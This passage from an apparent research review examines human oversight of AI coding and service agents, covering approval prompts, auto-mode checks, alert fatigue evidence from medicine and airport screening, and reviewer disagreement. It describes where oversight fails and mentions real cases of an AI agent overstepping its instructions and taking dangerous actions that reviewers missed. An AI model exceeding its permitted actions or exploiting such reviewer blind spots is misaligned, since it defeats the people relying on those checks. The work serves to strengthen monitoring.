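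Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. But auto mode encourages long unattended runs, which give an agent more time to do damage. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

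Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. If the grader and the automatic check miss the same kinds of harm, the count will tend to leave out the harm that auto mode lets through.

The flagged sessions can't show how much harm a user would avoid by switching to auto mode. But they make it less likely that auto mode is much worse than typical manual approval, especially since the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. The experiment on paid testers, which had different weaknesses, also pointed in the same direction. A stronger test would assign the default mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

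### A randomised experiment in customer service

The online retailer Alibaba used random assignment when it introduced a customer-service agent on its shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. For two weeks, all the workers handled their own chats. For the next 17 days, 302 of them supervised the agent on standardised requests and handled other requests themselves, while the remaining 345 carried on as before.

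The standardised requests made up only 5.8% of the chats. These chats became 16.8% shorter under the new system, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from those customers less often.

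Random assignment makes it unlikely that pre-existing differences between workers explain these results. However, the experiment compared a supervised agent with human workers. No group used an unsupervised agent or a different escalation rule, so the experiment can't show how much the supervision contributed.

To study the supervision, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by what happened in them. A monitoring algorithm handed a chat to the worker if the request exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or if the customer seemed frustrated (an emotional escalation). Workers could also take over on their own. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

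| What happened | Chats | Reported change in duration | Exact conversion | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over first | 1,362 | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

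The table has two columns for duration because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentage changes, which is inaccurate for large changes. The exact proportional change for a coefficient β is e^β − 1.

Human takeover preserved quality after technical escalations but made chats longer. The estimated change in ratings was −0.007 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.17, so a large decline is unlikely. Takeover was much less effective when the customer was already upset. These emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the point when technical escalations and workers' own interventions typically occurred. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing largely explains the difference.

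Chats were not escalated at random, so this conclusion is less secure than the overall results. The researchers matched chats on characteristics of the customer, the worker and the request, but some customers get angry more easily than others with the same characteristics, and might have given a human worker a low rating too. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save. The average of the rating changes in the table, weighted by the number of chats, is −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. This supports the matching as a whole, but doesn't check the split between types of escalation.

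After an emotional escalation, the workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and were less active in seeking information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seemed beyond rescue. The pay scheme may have contributed, because Alibaba's quality bonus appears to have applied only to requests the agent didn't handle.

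A simulation that gives every takeover the same chance of success would miss the differences between kinds of escalation. The average change in rating across the three kinds was about −0.23. A simulated worker based on that average would do worse than real workers on technical problems and far better with angry customers, and the simulation would show no benefit from detecting frustration earlier. A simulation meant to test when a person should step in needs a reviewer model whose success rate depends on the state of the work at takeover. For a coding agent, the relevant state might be whether it has already deleted a folder.

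### How developers and companies describe their oversight

Interviews can reveal people's reasons, which records and field experiments often leave unclear, and may turn up habits that a designer would never have thought to simulate. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described several shortcuts for reviewing an agent's finished work. They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library well, they often trusted the agent.

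These shortcuts save a lot of time, but each fails in certain conditions. Trusting the tests fails when code passes them despite a silent defect, as in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it. A reviewer model with a single catch rate can't represent these weaknesses, because the rate depends on whether the agent's mistakes are ones the shortcut reveals.

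How closely people checked an agent's work also depended on the task. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Most of the people interviewed gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched the agents work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so the interviews are better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

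In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines the *SWE-chat* records with other chat histories that developers had made public, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Outside researchers can examine these records without a company's permission, but people who publish their sessions may work differently from those who don't.

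Surveys can estimate how common a habit is if people report it accurately. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests more carefully when these involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. If they do, they could catch dangerous commands much more often than their behaviour on routine requests suggests.

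Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Most of that gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

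How much freedom developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review.

A simulation that uses one average reviewer overestimates the share of dangerous actions caught when less careful reviewers oversee the agents that take more of them. In a hypothetical company, half of the developers catch 80% of dangerous actions and half catch 20%, for an average of 50%. If the less careful half run agents that take three times as many dangerous actions, the company catches only 35% of them.

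Companies that build agents for their own staff or customers may impose tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It draws on a survey of practitioners and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. Teams also kept agents away from live systems, for instance by letting them write a report on a fault but not repair it.

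However, only 60 respondents answered the survey's question about steps, and many came through the researchers' networks and events. The study covered only systems that had reached a pilot or full release, so it would miss projects abandoned because nobody could supervise the agent. Practice has probably also changed since 2025, as Nuro's overnight runs suggest.

### Errors that nobody notices

The log records a refusal when a reviewer stops a dangerous action, but an action the reviewer misses is logged as an ordinary approval. The number of recorded errors therefore depends on how many occur and what share of them reviewers notice. If an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions a month and reviewers notice 40, the company records 40 incidents. If the reviewers become careless and notice only 20, recorded incidents fall by half, and oversight appears to have improved.

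Even careful tests on real data can leave out failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic measured an earlier version of the auto mode check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic knew about these actions only because an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them later. The test therefore couldn't include actions that employees approved and nobody later flagged, which might also be the hardest for the check to recognise.

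The raw record may still contain the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to annotate 95 failed benchmark runs and found that 72% contained information contradicting the error before the run failed. In most of those cases, no agent acted on it. But the researchers knew these runs had failed, so they knew where to look. In live use, somebody has to suspect a problem first, and the necessary record may not exist. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions, and an action such as reading a secret file may leave no trace in the finished code.

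A comparison group can reveal problems that don't show up in individual records. In the Alibaba experiment, neither the algorithm nor the worker stepped in for 35% of the agent's chats, and a company could have counted all of these as successes. But their ratings were 0.86 points lower than those of similar chats with human workers. Repeat contacts were about as common in both groups, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's manner, not to unsolved problems.

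Some consequences take much longer to appear. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes are discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. The team behind that agent and one other team send low-confidence results to experts, and also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random checks can find errors that would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

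## Alert fatigue and workload in established review jobs

A developer who approves a dangerous command by mistake may never find out. Breast screening has better records, because a cancer that a specialist misses on an X-ray often causes symptoms later, and the diagnosis then goes into a cancer registry. Hospitals log how doctors respond to drug warnings, and airports mix fake weapons into the images their security staff check. These jobs differ from supervising an AI agent, but they show how people review under real conditions, so researchers can use them to test the assumptions about tired reviewers built into simulations.

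### Override rates in hospitals

Prescribing software may interrupt a doctor with a warning, for example that the patient has an allergy. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the warning. Override rates of 49% to 96% are often quoted in discussions of alert fatigue, which is when people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action.

The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers. It describes software from 2006 or earlier, and it isn't a margin of error around a typical hospital's rate. Van der Sijs and colleagues recommended fixing faults in the software and the organisation, such as irrelevant warnings, unclear text and needless interruptions. They also noted a lack of research on what doctors are thinking when they override a warning,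 so the range isn't evidence that the doctors were tired.

Most newer figures are near or above the top of the range. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an override rate of 95% for 4.4 million warnings at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three warnings for every drug ordered for an inpatient. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings in one year.

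An override is a mistake only if the warning deserved action, and most warnings may not, so these figures are not failure rates. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) treat such figures as failure rates in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* when they conclude that an override rate above 90% makes warnings nearly futile. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, researchers checked patients' records for 382 warnings about 20 drugs and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. At that rate, a doctor who judged every warning correctly would still override 92.7% of them, compared with 100% for a doctor who never read them. The researchers chose drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all warnings could be higher.

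*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether overrides were appropriate in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the remaining warnings. The researchers reviewed eight random overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, but the other 158 included drug combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

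A warning can also affect care after the doctor overrides it. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a warning that urged doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 warnings and postponed another 14.6%. Most often, they said they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Yet in the randomised trial behind the study, 49.9% of patients whose doctors received the warnings got a recommended treatment or test, compared with 34.6% under usual care.

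Accepting a warning can also be a mistake. The warnings in that trial came with an order already ticked, and in four cases the doctor seems to have signed a drug order by accident. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on their list that they had never taken.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1 alert in 56 is true. If π is the share of cases that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous cases flagged and *f* the share of safe cases flagged, then

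**share of alerts that are true = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)**

Making the detector more sensitive hardly changes the share of alerts that are true. Even if it flagged every dangerous case, only 1 alert in 51 would be true. If it instead flagged 0.5% of safe cases rather than 5%, about 1 in 6.5 would be.

With 1 true alert in 56, a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread is right 98% of the time. At two minutes per alert, finding each dangerous case takes just under two hours. That is worthwhile if it saves a production database, but a busy doctor could reasonably decide that it's too much time to spend preventing an itchy rash.

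The same arithmetic applies to a security operations centre, where analysts investigate automatic warnings of possible break-ins to a computer network. A centre that monitors 100,000 events a day with the detector above would receive 5,085 alerts. Three analysts who each work eight hours and spend one minute per alert could investigate 1,440 of them. Unless they can tell in advance which alerts to open, they would reach only about 25 of the 90 real break-ins that the detector flagged, however attentive they are.

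### Four reasons for dismissing a warning

A single fatigue curve in a simulation can represent several problems, each needing a different remedy. Reviewers may be tired from hours of work, or habituated to a warning they have seen hundreds of times. They may also be rationally discounting a kind of warning they have learned is usually false, or they may lack the time to check.

| Cause | What the catch rate depends on | What should restore it |
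|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Hours worked since the last proper rest | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Habituation | How often the reviewer has seen similar warnings, over weeks or months | Fewer repeats, or a change in how the warning looks |
| Rational discounting | The share of such warnings that turned out to be true | A detector with fewer false alarms, or better evidence in each alert |
| Lack of time | The length of the queue and the minutes available per item | More reviewers or fewer items |

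Doctors discount some alerts for rational reasons. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician accepted a drug interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. Previous use is sensible to consider, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient.

In 70% of the Alabama allergy warnings, the patient had already received the drug, often after the hospital had recorded the allergy, so many of those warnings were probably false. But prescribers overrode 98.9% of the warnings for these patients and 98.8% of the warnings for patients with no record of receiving the drug. They also overrode 98.5% of warnings that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction. These rates should have differed more if prescribers had been weighing each case. Masud and colleagues suggest that some of the overriding was automatic. Physicians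 told them informally that prescribers often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason from the menu. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 90% of the warnings were about a drug other than the one listed as the allergy, and many of the warnings for patients with no record of receiving the drug may also have been false.

Rational discounting can turn into habituation. A doctor correctly learns that a warning is usually irrelevant, but eventually stops reading it and so can't notice when it is relevant. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia who described this happening. One had read an alert properly the first time and from then on just knew it wasn't relevant. Some paid attention again after changing jobs or making an error, then slipped back. The doctors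 described time pressure as a separate problem, and some said that an alert they dismissed quickly could still be a useful reminder.

An organisation that gets the cause of alert fatigue wrong may choose a remedy that doesn't work, such as extra breaks for a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts, or a brighter warning box for one who has 5,000 alerts to get through. If the cause is unknown, a better detector with fewer false alarms is a good place to start, because it makes each alert more believable and reduces repetition and workload.

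### Large field tests of tiredness

England's breast screening programme has provided one of the best tests of whether reviewers get worse as they work. Two specialists read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray), working through batches of about 35 women. If both read a batch in the same order and become less attentive as they go, both will be tired when they reach the last mammograms. Reversing the order for one reader would give every woman at least one fairly fresh reader.

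*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of whether two readers find more cancer when they work in opposite orders. The trial included 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when working in opposite orders and 0.87% when working in the same order. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to +0.04 percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.05 points.

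Individual readers had almost the same odds of detecting a cancer for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048). But a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for tiredness to develop. In most centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, although the trial result was the same in the 16 centres whose software hid it.

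Many readers went through several batches without stopping, so *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial's data to study sessions of up to 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. It also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Detection did not fall significantly. Over a long session, readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of that drop was in healthy women, who avoided unnecessary tests. The same pattern appeared when readers worked through the list backwards, so it wasn't caused by differences between the women at each end.

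The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further women (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008), a change that is not statistically significant but may still be real. Compounded over 100 women, it is a fall of about 4% in the odds, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings in Norway and found that correct detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false recalls fell by 19%. The two countries' results are therefore closer than they seem when one is summarised as "no decline" and the other as "a decline".

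| Reviewer | Change in detection over about 100 items |
|---|---|
| Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25 | −80% |
| FALCON's curve from the 1997 X-ray study | −15% |
| Norwegian radiologists | −5% |
| English readers | −4% (95% interval −11% to +2%) |

Even the milder of the two simulated curves is outside the English interval. This comparison treats the correct recalls in the 1997 study as cancers detected.

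*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) also found little effect, in a different kind of job. The team studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone. The journal approved the plan before the team had access to the data, which left little room to search for a pattern afterwards. The team predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their usual rating for each type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be on the safe side.

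Shifts overlapped in the afternoon, when incoming calls went roughly at random to nurses who had worked for 6.5 hours on average or to nurses who had just started. The tired nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.002 to 0.102), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (interval from 6% lower to 20% higher). Comparing calls before and after breaks didn't show the predicted effects either. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it had the predicted one.

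The nurse study can't show whether the ratings were correct, because the average would stay the same if tired nurses underrated some serious cases and overrated as many mild ones. But it does show how other causes could be mistaken for fatigue in logs. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of calls at eight in the morning and 21% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the rise is more likely due to different patients calling at night than to fatigue, which was predicted to have the same effect.

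Better evidence of harm comes from the end of very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. In a larger study of 2.9 million examinations, radiologists made more major errors on longer shifts, later in the shift and on busier days. The errors on busier days could reflect lack of time as much as tiredness. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites a study of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, which found that analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day, but lack of time could explain this too.

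### Why laboratory studies find more fatigue

The idea that attention fades quickly goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then tested this by having air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They too got worse after half an hour. Hundreds of studies followed, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier ones that had looked for the effect in real work.

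The clock task differs from reading mammograms in ways that could explain the conflicting results. The hand's jump lasts only a moment, so an observer who looks away misses it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. Mammogram readers also choose when to take breaks, and they know that a real patient may have cancer, while people in a laboratory know that nobody will be hurt.

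The pace of work seems to matter as well. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study of airport baggage screeners. Some worked for 20 minutes at a time, as usual, and others for up to an hour with a break whenever they wanted one. Both groups caught the same share of the fake threats the airport added to the images. But performance declined over time when the bags came quickly, so a simulation that models tiredness and workload separately could miss their combined effect.

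Answering an approval prompt is more like reading a mammogram than watching a radar screen, because the prompt stays on screen until the reviewer responds. Watching an agent's log scroll past is closer to the radar operator's job, and a rapid decline in performance is more plausible there. But the screening results offer little reassurance about approval prompts, because mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, take an annual test and review the cancers they missed, while most developers have nothing comparable.

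Anthropic's paid testers seemed to get worse within a single session, which isn't necessarily a contradiction. Fifty harmless prompts in a row could make testers habituated or sceptical without tiring them. Anthropic could test this by giving half the testers a 20-minute break just before the dangerous command. If the break made no difference, tiredness would be an unlikely explanation.

### Fake weapons in airport scanners

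Real weapons are so rare in luggage that a screener could work for years without seeing a bomb. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also decided faster that an image was safe, looked at fewer objects and raised fewer false alarms. In one undercover operation at American airports, screeners missed more than 70% of the mock knives, guns and explosives.

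Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose that every image gives the screener an impression of danger, which varies randomly around 0 for safe bags and around *d′* for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The screener raises the alarm if the impression is stronger than a threshold *x*. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

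**catch rate = Φ(d′ − x)**

**false-alarm rate = Φ(−x)**

A screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and knows that a share *p* of bags are dangerous, should set the threshold at

**x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′**

With *d′* = 2 and half the bags dangerous, the best threshold is 1, and the screener catches 84% of the threats and stops 16% of the safe bags. If only 2% of bags are dangerous, the best threshold rises to 2.95, and the same screener catches 17% of the threats and stops 0.2% of the safe bags. Real screeners should not behave like this, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a safe bag. If they treated a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would return to 1. Still, the example shows that a catch rate can fall sharply because danger is rare, even when the reviewer is well rested and has plenty of time.

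Many airports respond by using software to show screeners fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the software inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage during normal work. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and lets the airport measure their performance.

Planting fake threats almost entirely determines how often screeners expect to see a threat. If 1 bag in 100,000 contains a real threat and the software adds a fake one to 1 bag in 100, screeners see about a thousand fake threats for every real one. The airport can therefore set how common threats appear to be. The catch rate it measures applies only while the planting continues. If an airport planted images for a month and then stopped, its screeners would probably get worse again.

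Approval gates for agents could use the same method. A company could add one harmless imitation of a dangerous command to every 200 requests and tell the reviewer straight away whether they caught it. This would add only 0.5% to the workload. The imitations would have to resemble the dangerous commands that agents produce, or reviewers would learn to spot them. The company would also have to keep planting them for as long as it relied on the measured catch rate.

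### A more realistic reviewer model

The most useful change to a simulation would be to replace the fixed catch rate with a skill level and a threshold for flagging items, as in signal detection theory. The reviewer's catch rate would then depend on how common danger is and how serious each kind of mistake seems, and a more cautious reviewer would also raise more false alarms. The field data fit this well. In the English screening data, readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue stayed about the same during a session, but they became less willing to recall women. That shift mostly prevented false alarms, but it could let many more dangerous items through in a job where they look almost normal.

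The reviewer model should also learn from experience. If 55 of every 56 alerts of one kind are false, the simulated reviewer should come to trust that kind less, but not necessarily the others. The hospital interviews suggest that this learning lasts for weeks or longer and can become a habit, so a simulated night's rest shouldn't erase it. They don't show how fast people learn this, so a simulation should try several speeds.

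The simulation should limit reviewers' time separately, as in the example of the three security analysts. Its reviewers should also differ from one another. Among the busier Swedish nurses, the middle half gave the highest urgency rating to between 11.5% and 19.5% of calls, although differences in their shifts explain some of this variation. If reviewers can act later, as the doctors treating high blood pressure did, the simulation shouldn't assume that an overridden warning had no effect.

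The field data give little support for a steep decline from tiredness alone in the first hour or two, at least for trained people who set their own pace. The English results are consistent with a fall of 0% to 11% per 100 items. Researchers can still use a curve like Turan's as a stress test or to represent habituation. For shifts of ten hours or more, they should include a late decline, though its size is uncertain.

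After a break of 20 minutes or more, English readers went back to recalling more women for tests, and after a night's rest they recalled more still, but they did not find significantly more cancers in either case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose their own breaks and interrupting them less. A simulation in which each break restores full accuracy would make frequent compulsory breaks look beneficial, but in this programme they would probably lead to more healthy women being recalled.

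## Disagreement between reviewers

To calculate a catch rate, a researcher has to know which items were dangerous. Cancer registries eventually provide this information for breast screening, and banks usually learn which payments were fraudulent, but later events often don't show whether a coding agent should have asked before installing a package. Someone has to label every case in a simulation, because the simulation counts an error whenever the reviewer model disagrees with the label. If competent reviewers disagree about a case, the simulation will count some of them as wrong, and the choice of labeler determines which ones.

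### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose reviewers A and B check the same 100 actions. Each flags 10 as dangerous, including 5 that they both flag. They both pass 85, so they agree on 90% of the actions.

That sounds high, but two people who each flagged 10 actions at random would also agree most of the time. They would both flag an action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement between reviewers, corrects for this:

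**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The percentage of actions on which reviewers agree is a poor guide when danger is rare, because reviewers who mark most actions as safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 actions as dangerous, they would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had flagged 50 actions and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

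Each reviewer also misses half of what the other flags. B's measured performance depends entirely on which flags the researcher accepts as correct:

| Actions labelled dangerous | Number | B's catch rate | B's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that both reviewers flagged | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Those that A flagged | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Those that either reviewer flagged | 15 | 67% | 0 |

### Labels for agents' actions

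Turan had three language-model personas review the 125 coding-agent actions in the approval-gate simulation and measured their disagreement. Kappa across all three was 0.52. The cautious and strict-compliance personas agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with either (0.42 and 0.47). It labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious persona.

The cautious and pragmatic personas must therefore have disagreed on the safety of at least 42 actions. Their kappa implies at most 55 disagreements in total, so at least three quarters were about safety rather than whether to block an action or ask for approval.

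Turan makes clear that these figures come from models rather than people. A model told to be cautious will probably call fewer actions safe than one told to be pragmatic, so some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Real developers could disagree more or less than the models did.

Several studies have asked people to label agents' behaviour, mostly to check an automated judge. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether an agent's run was safe in 128 of 160 cases (80%). In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled each item, a thought or an action from an agent's run. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and all three differed on 11. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.74. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals judged 198 outputs from phone-operating agents, with a kappa between 0.69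 and 0.85 (95% interval). People in the last two studies agreed more than Turan's personas did, though Turan had deliberately chosen hard cases.

How well people agree also depends on the question. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), four annotators rated 100 groups of related cases on scales from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool calls, but only 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the figure for risk only to 91.7%, so when annotators disagreed about risk, they almost always differed by at least two points.

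In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labeled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's final labels in 80% to 88% of runs for the type of harm, but in only 60% to 72% for how the agent failed. Reviewers may agree that a run ended badly without agreeing on what went wrong, which makes it hard to label the step that a reviewer should have stopped.

### Facts, tolerance and inconsistency

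Two developers might disagree about deleting a folder because one wrongly thinks it contains only downloaded libraries. They might also both know that it contains an old draft, but disagree about whether losing the draft matters. Or one of them might have answered differently yesterday. Kappa does not distinguish between these disagreements, although they have different remedies.

Yan provides evidence on whether reviewers disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. Three annotators labelled 120 software tools by what each could do and what data it handled, and they agreed closely (alpha 0.88 for the type of action, kappa 0.89 for the sensitivity of the data). In the main experiment, people read plain descriptions of what an assistant was about to do and decided very differently. Of the 34 who approved every action individually, 12 let the assistant read their bank transactions,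 12 let it add travel insurance for $12, and 30 let it phone the airport. The comparison is indirect because the annotators and participants were different people doing different tasks, but it's unlikely that the participants split over the bank transactions because they disagreed about what reading them meant.

Some permissive decisions, however, are mistakes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 203 people each made 20 decisions about sharing data with an assistant. A quarter of the decisions included data the assistant's tools did not need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen. Even so, 97% of participants gave too much access at least once. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that people often approved a type of data for one purpose and refused it for another, and that few requests got the same answer from everyone.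 A label such as "sharing location is safe" would therefore be wrong for many users, and wrong some of the time for a single user.

Individuals can also be inconsistent. Before the task, some of Yan's participants said that an assistant should never take certain kinds of action, but they later approved 24 of 56 requests for those actions. This may have been reasonable, because the requests gave details that the earlier question lacked.

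Showing one reviewer the same case twice is a cleaner test, because it excludes differences in standards between reviewers. According to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who re-read breast biopsies after six months repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of cases with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Much of the disagreement between two pathologists about atypia could therefore arise even if both had the same standards.

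A reviewer model can represent these causes separately. Misreading the facts lowers a reviewer's skill in the signal detection model, while different tolerances give reviewers different thresholds. Inconsistency adds random variation from one reading to the next. Showing reviewers more information may help with misread facts, but it won't settle whether a $12 purchase needs permission. The user or the organisation has to decide that.

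### Disagreement in pathology and content labelling

Pathologists disagree on some diagnoses, although their years of training and shared diagnostic categories might be expected to make them agree more than software developers. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience examined slides of 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight gave the same diagnosis in 53.5% of cases, and at least five did in 90.9%. Kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, an early form that has not grown into deeper skin.

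The experts also had different thresholds. On the same slides, one diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of cases and another in 18.6%. In the 72 cases without a majority, the official answer came from the most experienced pathologist, who had diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any of the others. This pathologist labeled 37 of those cases invasive melanoma and 6 non-invasive. With a different tie-breaker, the official answers might have been quite different.

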